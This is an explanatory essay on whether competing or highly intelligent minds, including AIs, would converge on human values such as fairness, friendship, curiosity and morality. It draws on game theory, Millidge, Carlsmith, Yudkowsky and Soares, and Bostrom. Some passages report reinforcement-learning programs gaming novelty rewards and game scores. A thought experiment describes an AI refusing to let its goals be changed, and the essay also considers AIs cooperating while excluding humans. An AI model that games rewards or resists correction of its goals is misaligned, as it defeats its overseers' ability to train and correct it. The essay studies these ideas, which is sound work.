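The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls p the "shadow of the future", and mentions the suggestion that it explains why people are more courteous in villages than in big cities. It also explains why the traders must not know which meeting will be their last. If they knew it would be the tenth, they would have nothing to lose by cheating then, so they would have no reason to behave at the ninth either, and so on back to the first. This argument assumes that everyone reasons perfectly and knows that everyone else does. That assumption is probably too strong, because in practice people who play long games of a fixed length usually cooperate until the last few rounds.

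In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments for computer programs that played the repeated game, and a program called tit for tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. This is much milder than punishing a cheat forever, so cheating becomes slightly more tempting. A player can cheat once, accept a 0 in the next round as punishment, and then carry on as before. Those two rounds bring 5, compared with 3 + 3p for cooperating in both, so p now has to be at least 2/3 for cooperating to do at least as well.

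Tit for tat also copes badly with accidents. If one trader's crate arrives empty by mistake, the other retaliates, and they take turns punishing each other until another mistake interrupts them. Over a long game they average (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 a round instead of 3. They would do better to forgive some defections, but not too many. Against a partner who forgives a fraction g of them, cheating once and then cooperating brings 5 + 3g over two rounds, compared with 6 for cooperating in both. If the game is almost certain to continue, the cheat gains nothing as long as g is no more than 1/3. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the best rate of forgiveness for these payoffs at 25%, but the formula it quotes also gives 1/3.)

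This reason for letting some offences go applies to any creature, human or not, that makes occasional mistakes and can't always tell an accident from a betrayal. The best policy depends on how the others behave, though. In a tournament held about twenty years after Axelrod's, under nearly the same rules, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty.

### Stable but unfair

Selfish creatures can cooperate in the repeated game, but they won't necessarily do so. If everyone always defects, nobody gains by being the first to stop. According to what game theorists call the folk theorem, any level of mutual cooperation, from none to complete, can be stable if the future matters enough. Two species in identical circumstances could therefore settle into very different customs.

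Some of the stable arrangements are also unfair. Suppose a peasant always cooperates, while a lord cooperates only every second round. The lord averages 4 a round and the peasant 1.5. If either departs from this pattern, both defect from then on and get 1 a round. When another round is at least 85% likely, neither gains by departing from it. The peasant would much prefer an equal relationship, but refusing to cooperate would leave the peasant worse off.

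The peasant's position improves if there are other lords. A peasant who can find a lord offering 3 a round has no reason to accept 1.5, so the greedy lord must offer better terms or end up alone. The evolutionary psychologist Nicolas Baumard and his colleagues argue that this freedom to choose partners leads to fairness, and that morality grew from that fairness. Roberts (2013), in *Competitive morality*, replies that mutual benefit explains only part of morality, and adds competitive altruism, in which individuals invest in behaviour that makes them attractive as partners. On this view, someone might be more generous than a fair bargain requires because generous people attract better friends.

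If fairness comes from partner choice, living together isn't enough to produce it. Wilson's termites can't take their labour to another colony, so they would be under little pressure to develop a sense of fair shares, however social they were. Species whose members can leave would be more likely to develop one.

### A society of competing machines

The fullest recent statement of the convergence argument is *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026), the text of a December 2025 keynote about AI. Millidge was responding to a fear that the blogger Scott Alexander had described in "Meditations on Moloch". If huge numbers of AIs competed for resources, those that used any of them on art or kindness might lose to those that didn't, until only the drive to grow and reproduce was left.

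Millidge replies that our values came out of this kind of competition. A group that works together can beat individuals who fight alone, but only if it can deal with cheats. He thinks affection, play and anger all have uses, and so does envy, which makes people resist anyone who is becoming too powerful to restrain. Rules such as "thou shalt not steal" save people from working out each time whether a theft would provoke retaliation. He thinks AIs with the same problems might even reinvent something like liberalism, which lets people who disagree work together.

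His other evidence comes from plankton. They compete fiercely in an ocean that offers few separate niches, yet no single type has replaced the rest. When one type becomes common, others evolve to counter it, and rarer types gain an advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. It is a good reason to doubt that competition would make all AIs identical. But plankton presumably have no values, and a process that keeps producing variety might produce many kinds of mind that are nothing like ours.

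Millidge does not expect human-like values to evolve everywhere. He gives six conditions:

| Condition | Why it matters | Would AIs meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Others can band together against a bully | Perhaps not, if one AI pulls far ahead |
| Dealings that benefit both sides | There is something to gain by cooperating | Less often, if each AI has a single goal |
| A need to prevent cheating and deception | Many values exist to do this | Perhaps not, if AIs can read one another's minds |
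| Memory and reputation | Cheats suffer for it later | Probably better than humans do |
| Good communication | Large groups can make and keep agreements | Probably much better than humans do |
| Limited computing power | Minds need simple rules | Perhaps not, if they can calculate every case |

The condition about power follows from the repeated game. Call the payoffs T for cheating a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. With permanent punishment, a player does best to cooperate when:

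p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, this gives the 1/2 found earlier. A powerful player has a higher P because it can manage without partners. If it gets 2.5 a round when everyone refuses to deal with it, the required chance of another round rises to 0.8. If it gets 3, it loses nothing by being shunned and has no selfish reason to cooperate. However, Millidge points out that being more powerful than any single rival is very different from being "more powerful than everybody." An AI that could defeat any one rival might still lose to ten of them acting together.

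Reputation fits into the same model. If a victim or its friends notice cheating with probability q, permanent punishment deters it when the probability of another round, p, is at least 1/(1 + q). Another round therefore has to be at least 67% likely if they notice half of all cheating, and about 91% likely if they notice a tenth of it. Gossip and long memories should therefore be useful to almost any social species whose members sometimes cheat.

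If AIs could detect every planned betrayal by inspecting one another's code, they could refuse to deal with a cheat before it did any harm, and even strangers who met only once could cooperate safely. Millidge thinks many human values would then disappear, though he adds that this might be good. An AI in such a society would always behave honestly, but since cheating would be impossible, there would be no pressure on it to value honesty.

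Instead of trading, two AIs could also merge into one mind that pursues both sets of goals, after which neither would have to trust the other. In the online discussion of Millidge's talk, a commenter gives the example of a large mind that wants paperclips and a small one that wants staples, with 1% of the bargaining power. They could merge into a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both might be better off by their own standards.

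An AI could also fill every new computer it acquired with copies of itself. Two exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma will make the same choice, so they will get either 3 each or 1 each. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes it rational to cooperate, since neither copy causes the other's choice. Copies that cooperated would resemble a hive of perfect clones, with even less need than bees for rules about dealing with strangers. The copies could still come to differ over time. Millidge likens part of a merged mind to a cancer if it starts reproducing for its own benefit.

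### Habit, calculation and affection

Even if AIs or aliens did evolve to cooperate, they might not value cooperation for its own sake. One commenter thinks Millidge conflates two distinctions. The first is between valuing friendship for its own sake and being friendly for the benefits. The second divides minds that are friendly for the benefits into those that follow a habit they adopted when it was useful and those that work out the advantage each time.

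Habits of this kind are easy to drop. The commenter remembers learning as a child to ask their parents for lifts, and dropping the habit almost as soon as it stopped being useful. Someone who has walked the same way for decades will change their gait within moments of putting on high heels. Neither change takes great intelligence. An alien that is loyal only out of habit may take slightly longer to notice that betrayal has become profitable than one that calculates every time, but neither is a friend in the ordinary sense.

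The prisoner's dilemma can show exactly how friendship differs from calculation. Suppose a player adds to its own payoff w times what the other player gets. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the player will cooperate when w is at least 2/3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the player will cooperate when w is at least 1/4. A player with a w of at least 2/3 will therefore cooperate whatever the other does, even in a single meeting with someone it will never see again, which a selfish player has no reason to do. Another commenter makes the related point that humans already merge their goals a little by caring about their friends and families.

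The repeated game by itself requires only the right behaviour, whatever the motive. Fig trees, for example, often drop figs in which wasps have laid eggs without bringing pollen, and the wasps' young die. This punishes cheats without anger, since a tree has no brain. The essay *niceness is unnatural* argues that kindness was only one of many ways to get the benefits it gave our ancestors, and that human kindness depended on details of their surroundings and brains, including limited calories and slow nerve cells.

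A reader of the keynote suggests that evolution could have produced tool-using social omnivores with instincts as different from ours "as a crab leg is from a mouse leg." Both legs let an animal walk, but they share very little structure. The same reader describes a range of things that could count as affection, all of which a biologist watching from a distance might call friendship. At one end, a creature has merely learned that a certain companion tends to be around when there is food. At the other, it seeks out that companion, feels better near it, grooms it and tries to help it.

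Affection may have one advantage over calculation. Suppose two partners both know they will work together exactly ten times. Perfect calculators should defect in every round, by the backward reasoning above, and finish with 10 points each. Partners with a w of 2/3 would cooperate throughout and finish with 30. If others can tell who really cares, caring makes someone a more attractive partner, and selection could favour the real feeling over an imitation. This is probably the best reason to expect some aliens to have true friends. Such selection may also be part of why humans blush and find it hard to fake a smile.

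But this depends on there being no easier way to earn trust. An AI that could show others its code might instead install a rule that made it keep a particular promise, then delete the rule when the promise expired. The rule would do the same job as affection, but only until then. A commenter compares the keynote's optimism to Schmidhuber's hope that an AI rewarded for compressing data would make art. Friendship is better for competing minds than constant fighting, and art gives such an AI more to compress than an empty room does, but in both cases something else might work better.

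Millidge grants that very capable minds might not need values. He thinks their societies would still look like civilisations, with a great deal of cooperation, but that beneath it their members would constantly calculate the best time to defect, which might turn out to be never. Humans who dealt with such minds would have little to complain about as long as the minds saw no advantage in defecting.

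### Who belongs to the group

Cooperation also doesn't have to include everyone. Several people in the discussion of Millidge's talk worry that machines might build trust, reputations and even affection among themselves while leaving humans out. One of them draws a comparison with corporations, arguing that it is useful for companies to have reputations and keep agreements, but hardly anyone cares about a company for its own sake, and a world containing only companies would be "a dead one".

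Another commenter points to how humans treat other animals. People who are honest with their neighbours and generous to their friends also keep billions of chickens in cages. In repeated-game terms, a chicken can't refuse to deal with a farmer, find a better one or organise a coalition, so the pressures that made humans considerate towards one another never applied to how they treat chickens. Some people care about chickens anyway, so their concern must have another source, perhaps empathy extending to creatures it did not evolve for.

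Human cooperation could also make us vulnerable. People often keep to rules even when they would gain by breaking them, which works well while most others do the same. A reader of the keynote argues that this cooperation would collapse if fast-copying, selfish machines arrived and took advantage of it. Axelrod's game has a similar weakness. When nearly everyone plays tit for tat, players who always cooperate do just as well and can spread. Once there are enough of them, a newcomer who always defects can do very well.

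In reply, Millidge concedes that competition doesn't always produce goodness, though it can and did in human evolution. He still thinks many paths may lead to cooperation, but he accepts that this cooperation "doesn't have to involve humans" and might not involve values we would think of as good. This is a much weaker claim than the idea that living together makes any society kind. It is also easier to believe, because every example of kindness we know of comes from creatures that share our biology.

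### Neighbours who love paperclips

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, questions the assumption made so far that aliens or AIs would have to share some of our values to treat us well. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and would take humans apart for materials. Carlsmith thinks an important difference between us and Clippy is that many of us care what others want even when we don't want it ourselves. In his view, people often miss this by describing the difference only in terms of what we and Clippy want to fill the universe with.

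Carlsmith discusses an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer built by very slow aliens. The aliens' society includes something like factory farming, and Fridman would like that society to be very different. Yudkowsky nevertheless acknowledged that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter them all to escape. Carlsmith concludes that niceness gives other people's preferences some weight of their own. The aliens don't want to die, and that alone is a reason not to kill them, whether or not their way of life has any appeal.

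Carlsmith has in mind something close to good manners between neighbours, such as leaving others alone in their own homes, helping them when it's easy to, and not enslaving them. He rejects the view that we should simply satisfy as many preferences as possible, partly because it would have to count the preferences of sadists.

To show how far this can go without shared tastes, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they spend nearly all their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their gardens and garages. Their neighbours may find this pointless, but can live beside them as easily as beside people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. In a later version of the story, the sect grows rich honestly and eventually uses most of the universe's resources for paperclips. Carlsmith would consider that a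 catastrophic waste, but a very different problem from being murdered.

The sect doesn't share its neighbours' taste in hobbies, but it does share one of their social values, respect for what belongs to others. Selfish traders might behave the same way without this value, but only while the other side could punish them for cheating.

Carlsmith thinks that the usefulness of niceness helps explain why humans came to value it for its own sake, and that it might remain useful for at least part of the time that humans share the world with advanced AI. But he notes that the practical benefits of tolerance often depend on the parties having broadly similar power, which was also Millidge's first condition, and he does not claim that many kinds of mind would converge on niceness.

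In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith was less hopeful about the long run, arguing that good values might lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. If one civilisation grows by 2% a year and another, which spends more on music and on looking after its neighbours, grows by 1%, then after 1,000 years the first will have grown about 19,000 times as much as the second. Millidge expects that other minds would have strong incentives to band together against an AI that wanted only paperclips. They would have to do so while they were still stronger together than the AI.

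## Does an intelligent mind need curiosity, boredom or pleasure?

Fairness and friendship matter only to a mind that has others to deal with, but even a mind alone in the universe has to learn how the world works. Some people conclude that any intelligent mind must have certain human drives. They argue that a mind that never explored would never learn much, so it would need curiosity to start exploring and boredom to stop it from getting stuck. They also argue that a mind without these feelings would notice the problem and give them to itself.

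Yudkowsky and Soares, writing on If Anyone Builds It, argue that a mind has to investigate things but doesn't have to enjoy it. They think the need to investigate is probably why animals evolved curiosity. Human curiosity combines an impulse to investigate new things with pleasure in finding the answer and a conviction that knowledge is valuable for its own sake. People also feel some kinship with other curious animals, such as a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container. Only the investigating produces knowledge, and a mind could have other reasons to do it.

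### What a look is worth

Decision theorists have a measure of how much it helps to find something out, which they call the value of information. It is the expected result of the best choice after learning the answer, minus the expected result of the best choice now:

VOI = Σ P(answer) × max EU(action | answer) − max EU(action)

The sum covers every possible answer, EU is expected utility, and "max" means the figure for the best available action.

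Suppose a machine that wants only gold comes across an odd patch of ground. Digging it up would cost 50 units of gold in fuel, and there is a 2% chance that it hides a chest worth 1,000. Digging blindly has an expected result of 0.02 × 1,000 − 50 = −30, so the machine's best choice for now is to walk on and get 0. But it also has a metal rod that would show for certain whether the chest is there. If the rod hits a chest, the machine will dig and gain 950. Otherwise it will walk on. The value of information is therefore:

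0.02 × 950 + 0.98 × 0 − 0 = 19

The machine should use the rod if it costs less than 19 to do so. An onlooker who saw the machine stop, prod the ground and start digging might well call it curious. If the chest could hold only 40, nothing the rod revealed would make digging worthwhile, so the value of information would be zero and the machine would have no reason to use the rod.

Someone who notices an odd patch of ground usually has no idea what might be under it, let alone that it has a 2% chance of hiding something valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human hunches about what deserves a look come from evolution, which favoured the useful ones, and that a calculating mind could also learn from past cases. If ten of the last 500 odd patches hid something valuable, it could estimate the chance at 2%. It might decide always to investigate strange squawking in the bathroom, but to check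 discoloured ground only when that takes little effort. It might even choose better than we do, since students are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

If such a mind began completely certain that nothing is ever hidden in the ground, it would see no value in looking, so it would never look or discover its mistake. It needs some initial doubt or a habit of exploring, though neither has to involve any feeling.

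A mind that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would gain little from also feeling curious. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding that feeling to taking a drug that makes you delighted whenever you open a car door. The drug wouldn't make you better at buying groceries, and if you got addicted, you might stand there opening and closing the door.

### Levers and cheesecake

Boredom drives people away from what they have already tried. A mind without boredom could instead calculate how to balance exploring, which means trying options to find out how good they are, against exploiting, which means using the best one found so far.

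Suppose a machine has two levers. Lever A always pays 6. Lever B also pays the same amount every time, but the machine doesn't know how much. It thinks there is a 30% chance that B pays 10 and a 70% chance that it pays nothing. B is therefore worth only 3 on average, and a machine with one pull left should choose A. If it has more pulls left, it can try B once and then stick with the better lever:

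| Pulls left | Expected total from always pulling A | Expected total from trying B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 17.4 |
| 4 | 24 | 24.6 |
| 100 | 600 | 715.8 |

With at least four pulls left, the machine should try B, even though it isn't bored with A. If B turns out to pay 10, a machine that started with 100 pulls will pull B another 99 times. A person might get bored with B long before that and go back to A.

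Yudkowsky and Soares give an extreme example of this, an imaginary superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it has to try different ones. If it had a billion galaxies, it might spend a million years turning one of them into every plausible kind of cheesecake, never eating the same kind twice. Once further improvement would be negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best kind it had found and eat that until the end of time.

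The eater makes no mistake by its own standards. It scores its life by the number of cheesecakes it eats, weighted by how tasty they are, and repetition doesn't lower the score. Searching for a tastier cheesecake would use one galaxy, a billionth of what the eater has. If the search made all the later cheesecakes a millionth tastier, the gain would be a thousand times what the search used up. The eater would know that a human would find its life unbearably dull, but it would have no reason to care.

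Many people want variety for its own sake. If a cake loses some of its appeal each time they eat it, switching to a slightly worse one can be the right choice for them. Schmidhuber's learner, which seeks compression progress, would also switch, because it would learn nothing from the thousandth identical cake.

The example depends on an unchanging world in which the best cheesecake stays the best and the eater has no rivals. If the payouts of the two levers drifted over time, the machine would occasionally have to retry the one it had rejected. A mind in a changing world would therefore have a lasting reason to explore, and its life might look much less monotonous than the cheesecake eater's.

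### Winning without enjoying it

The chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without feeling pleasure or pain. It looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best score if its opponent replies well. Pleasure and pain can seem even more basic than curiosity, since people might not bother to do anything without them, but Stockfish's developers didn't think it necessary to make it enjoy winning.

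Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that pain began as a thermostat-like reflex that jerked a limb away from whatever was damaging it. Animals later evolved a central signal for "Don't Do That Again", which heat and cold sensors could trigger. Humans can also work out which action caused the pain, so even the thought of repeating it feels bad. A mind built around prediction could leave out the bad feeling. If it expected a plan to score 8 and the plan scored 3, it would lower its estimate for similar plans and choose differently next time.

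Stockfish is a limited example, because its designers specified what counts as winning and chess has fixed rules. A mind that learns from its own mistakes needs some signal that things went worse than expected, such as the gap between 8 and 3. In reinforcement learning, a low reward does part of the job that pain does in animals. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the resemblance, but doubt that training language models this way leads to a central system of pleasure and pain like ours. They offer little evidence for that doubt, but a mind's need for such a signal doesn't show that the signal has to be painful.

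### Too many futures to count

The calculating mind's weakness is how much it has to calculate. To work out exactly what an observation is worth, it has to consider every possible result, what it would do next, and what further observations would then be worth. Suppose it can inspect any of ten things, each with two possible results. Planning one step ahead means considering 20 cases. Planning five steps ahead means considering 3.2 million, and ten steps ahead about ten trillion.

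Real minds therefore use shortcuts. Millidge counts play and curiosity among them, calling them "very simple exploration drives". A rule such as "look at whatever seems unfamiliar" takes far less computation than the full calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares think that whatever makes AIs investigate things will probably differ from both human curiosity and the full calculation. So the disagreement is about how closely a practical shortcut would resemble the human ones.

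Machine-learning researchers have built several forms of artificial curiosity. A simple one gives the learner a bonus each time it visits a situation, and the bonus shrinks with each repeat visit. If the bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit, it is 1 on the first, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

Counting visits doesn't work well in a complicated video game, where almost every screen differs from the others in some detail. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) instead measured unfamiliarity with two neural networks. The first had fixed random settings and turned each screen into a list of numbers. The second learned to predict that list. Its predictions were worse for screens unlike those it had seen, so the researchers used the size of its error as the bonus.

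They tried this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is full of deadly obstacles and can have hundreds of steps between rewards. The program averaged 8,152 points with the bonus and 2,497 without it, while an average human scored 4,753. Programs that received the bonus but no reward for points still found more than half of the rooms. In some other games, such as Solaris, the bonus made little difference.

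Shortcuts like this can go wrong. A program that gets a bonus whenever it fails to predict what comes next may get stuck in front of a television showing static, which it can never learn to predict. Burda and colleagues saw something similar when they tested such a bonus in a game that sometimes repeated the program's last move at random. Near a doorway, the program couldn't predict whether one more step would take it through, so it ended up going back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points.

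Once the researchers' own program had collected all the points it could reliably get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull that could kill it. The researchers suspect that dangerous situations stayed novel because the program had rarely managed to get into them. Rewarding a program for improving its predictions, rather than for prediction errors, would avoid the problem with the television, but they considered that such methods needed too much computation to use on a large scale.

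### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Researchers now use similar rewards to train language models. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) gave a small model a bonus for surprising answers, meaning those whose words it had assigned low probability. It averaged 50.6 on four sets of maths problems, compared with 48.2 without the bonus. When the bonus stayed at full strength throughout training, the average was again 48.2. The best schedule kept the bonus high early in training and then cut it sharply. This fits the example of the levers, where exploring helps only while there is time left to use what it reveals.

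A model can also earn this sort of bonus without discovering anything. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherently. Dai and colleagues guarded against this by capping the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward. According to *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026), if a program's memory allows a place to count as new more than once, the program can keep collecting rewards by cycling through a few places.

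In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, object to calling the maths bonus curiosity because it measures the model's surprise at its own words rather than at anything in the world. They would call a system curious if it predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions, acts in order to improve them, and retains what it learns. A system could do all this without feeling anything. The gold-seeking machine would probably not count as curious, because it looks only when the answer might lead to gold. If two actions were equally useful for getting gold, a curious system would prefer the more informative one.

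Language models can also be trained with a rough equivalent of boredom. When they do household chores in a text game called ALFWorld, they often get stuck, for instance by repeating the same impossible action. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalized a model whenever an action produced a message that the model had already seen in that game. Each penalty was a fortieth of the reward for finishing the task. The model finished 94.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% and 90.6% for two rival training methods. Only 11.5% of its steps were repetitive, compared with 45.3% for the first rival method. The researchers used a small model and say that larger ones may get stuck less often anyway.

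A model can learn to explore without any reward for novelty. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, rewarded a model only for doing its tasks, but gave it up to three attempts at each one. If it succeeded on a later attempt, part of the credit went to what it had done on the earlier ones. These were the success rates, compared with those of the best standard training method:

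| Task | First attempt, standard | First attempt, new method | Within three attempts, standard | Within three attempts, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (simulated online shopping) | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the new method did worse on the first attempt but much better over three attempts, similar to how trying lever B loses a little at first. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because the model explored as a means to success. But the model could have learned exploration as a useful habit, without calculating the value of information.

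Skill at a task doesn't guarantee a habit of investigating unexpected discoveries. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) gave language models everyday digital chores, such as managing emails and calendars, and added a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". The models saw this documentation in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%.

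Another AI read the models' reasoning and found that they had generally ignored the planted solutions rather than rejected them, which is evidence against the explanation that they suspected a trap. More time to reason made one model much more likely to use solutions planted in two other sets of tasks, but barely more likely to use those planted in the chores. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may notice such solutions more often. One of the models completed about 40% of the chores without any planted help, so it was fairly capable despite ignoring solutions that most people would have found hard to resist.

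### From shortcut to value

A mind that explores because training rewarded it might come to want novelty for its own sake, just as people like sugar for its taste. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may get some useful strategies "mixed into their terminal values just like humans did". They also think an AI rewarded for exploring early in training might develop its own instincts about what to investigate, though these probably wouldn't match human curiosity.

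The experiments above don't show that this has happened. A program that jumps over skulls may only be doing what it gets a bonus for. Better evidence would be a revealed preference for novelty, in which a system kept exploring long after the bonus had gone, even when this meant giving up another goal.

A commenter on Millidge's talk doubts that a capable AI would need curiosity, because it could work out that it ought to explore, which is no harder than working out quantum mechanics. The same commenter notes that people easily drop old habits, but considers the drives that evolution gave us much more robust. It isn't obvious whether a trained taste for novelty would be more like a habit or an evolved drive. Training shapes a network's basic dispositions, as evolution shaped ours, but it does so through the network's own experience, as learning does.

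Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that an AI with a basic drive for curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This makes sense if the AI values curiosity only as a means. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have a good reason to keep the drive, because the replacement would make it pass up discoveries that served no other purpose.

Even then, its idea of novelty might be very different from ours. Dupty and colleagues' penalty applies only when two messages match exactly, so a message with any change in wording counts as new. A mind that came to hate repetition in this sense might be content to watch a digital clock showing the date and time forever, because the display would never repeat exactly.

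## Would greater intelligence lead a mind to human morality?

Many people expect that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that cruelty is wrong, much as it would see that a proof is valid, and would then stop being cruel. Sidgwick expected something similar of his superior bee. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), describe an "unspoken assumption" that more intelligent AI systems will also be more moral.

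The expectation usually combines four claims:

1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone wants.
2. A mind more intelligent than ours would discover them.
3. Once it had discovered them, it would act on them.
4. These truths resemble human morality.

Each of these claims needs its own argument. Someone who is 80% confident in the first, and 80% confident in each later one if those before it are true, should be only about 41% confident in all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar separation, noting that philosophers dispute whether intelligent creatures would converge on moral insights at all, and that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might recognise those insights and still not act on them.

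### Reason and the ends it serves

The classic case against the expectation comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reason can tell us what is true and how to get what we want, but not what to want in the first place. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Someone with that preference would be monstrous, but wouldn't have made a mistake in reasoning. The argument goes roughly like this:

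1. Reasoning produces beliefs.
2. Beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire.
3. So better reasoning will improve a mind's means but won't give it new ultimate ends.

Hume's critics usually deny the second premise. They think that some beliefs, such as the belief that an act is wrong, can motivate by themselves.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied a similar idea to AI and named it the orthogonality thesis. He thinks a mind with nearly any level of intelligence could have nearly any final goal. He allows for several exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind can't be said to have a goal unless the goal is connected to its decisions. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

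The thesis is also about what is possible in principle, not what is likely or easy to build. Bostrom thinks an AI that only calculates digits of π would probably be easier to make than one with human values. He expects evolved aliens to be more like us than an AI need be. They might care about food, injury, offspring or reputation.

Bostrom's definition of intelligence matters even more. He means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is narrower than what many philosophers mean by rationality. He borrows the British philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except for pain on Tuesdays. On Sunday, the man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be highly intelligent by this definition.

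Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's claim that beliefs can't motivate without desires. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a mind could be a superb planner without ever forming those beliefs, or it could have other desires strong enough to override them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an August 2026 paper, rejects the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution would produce a genius that cared only about paperclips, but it doesn't favour human values in particular. Wilson's termites, for example, would learn what they needed to know to run a termite colony.

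AI training provides some evidence that greater intelligence would not lead a mind to human morality. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), points out that researchers can use reinforcement learning to make a program skilful at earning almost any kind of score. If a video-game program can collect more points by going round in circles than by playing the game properly, it may learn to circle forever. Dung leaves open whether a program could learn the full range of real-world skills from just any reward. He also treats the reward as the system's goal, which is too simple because training can produce other goals, much as evolution favoured reproduction but produced people who want other things, such as ice cream.

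Fears about AI don't require the full thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a weaker version, which says that making an AI very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. That could be true even if many combinations of intelligence and goals were impossible.

### A machine that turns down happiness

A mind that began with an odd goal might not abandon it on reflection. Yudkowsky and Soares, writing on If Anyone Builds It, explain why with the example of an AI that wants only tiny titanium cubes. Suppose someone urges this AI to rebuild itself so that it can be happy. It understands happiness perfectly, and it correctly predicts that the rebuilt version would be delighted with the change and would never want to go back. But it also predicts that the rebuilt version would spend some of its resources on being happy instead of on making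 cubes, so it might refuse.

Suppose a mind chooses whatever leads to the most cubes. If it expects to make a million cubes by staying as it is and 600,000 by changing, it will decline to change. Greater intelligence would only make its forecast more accurate.

People reason the same way when the roles are reversed. Suppose an alien offered you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would beg not to be changed back. You would still have no reason to take it, because you would be giving up everything you care about now.

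The argument depends on which goal the mind uses to judge the future. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V₀ the mind's goal when it makes the choice, and V_t the goal it will have at time t. It could try to maximise either of these totals:

Σ V₀(s_t), which judges every moment by its present goal

Σ V_t(s_t), which judges each moment by the goal it will have then

The cube-maker uses the first total, so it keeps its goal. A mind that used the second would have a reason to change its goal to something very easy to satisfy, such as wanting the world to be exactly as it is. Neither total gives either mind a particular reason to become kind.

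*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes that a rational agent has to protect its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and knows that she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she will stop halfway. By the paper's reasoning, she never fails to pursue a goal she has, because by the second day she no longer has it. A critic replied in an online discussion of the paper that she goes wrong on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but gives up the means of getting one.

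The critic seems right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue, rather than just to succeed at whatever she happens to want at the time. In the same discussion, the paper's defender accepts that an AI might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. If the paper is right, the cube-maker could drop its goal without being irrational, but its new goal could as easily be making paperclips as being kind.

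In some situations, a mind would also have good reason to change its own goals. Bostrom mentions agents that do so to earn others' trust, or because they already want to become more compassionate. He also gives the example of people who may not like children much but decide to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake. In each case, something the agent already wants leads it to the new goal.

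The argument applies to good values as well as bad ones. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. People who cared about babies would refuse it, even if they were offered a reward and were certain of escaping any consequences. She thinks a self-improving AI might similarly keep a concern for humans if it truly identified with that concern. This explains how a mind could stay moral, but not how the cube-maker could become moral.

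People sometimes change their deepest values, and philosophers have asked why an AI could not do the same. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. This is not very convincing as an account of human values, since people also care about justice or God for its own sake, and sometimes change their minds about both. A better explanation for why people change is that they have many values, which conflict. Someone who loves both animals and bacon has a conflict to think through, while the cube-maker, with its single goal, does not. An AI with hundreds of goals might reflect and change a great deal, but its eventual values would depend on the goals it started with.

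### Does acting for reasons commit a mind to respecting others?

Followers of Immanuel Kant think that this picture leaves something out. They argue that an agent commits itself to respecting others simply by acting for reasons. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives an argument that goes roughly as follows:

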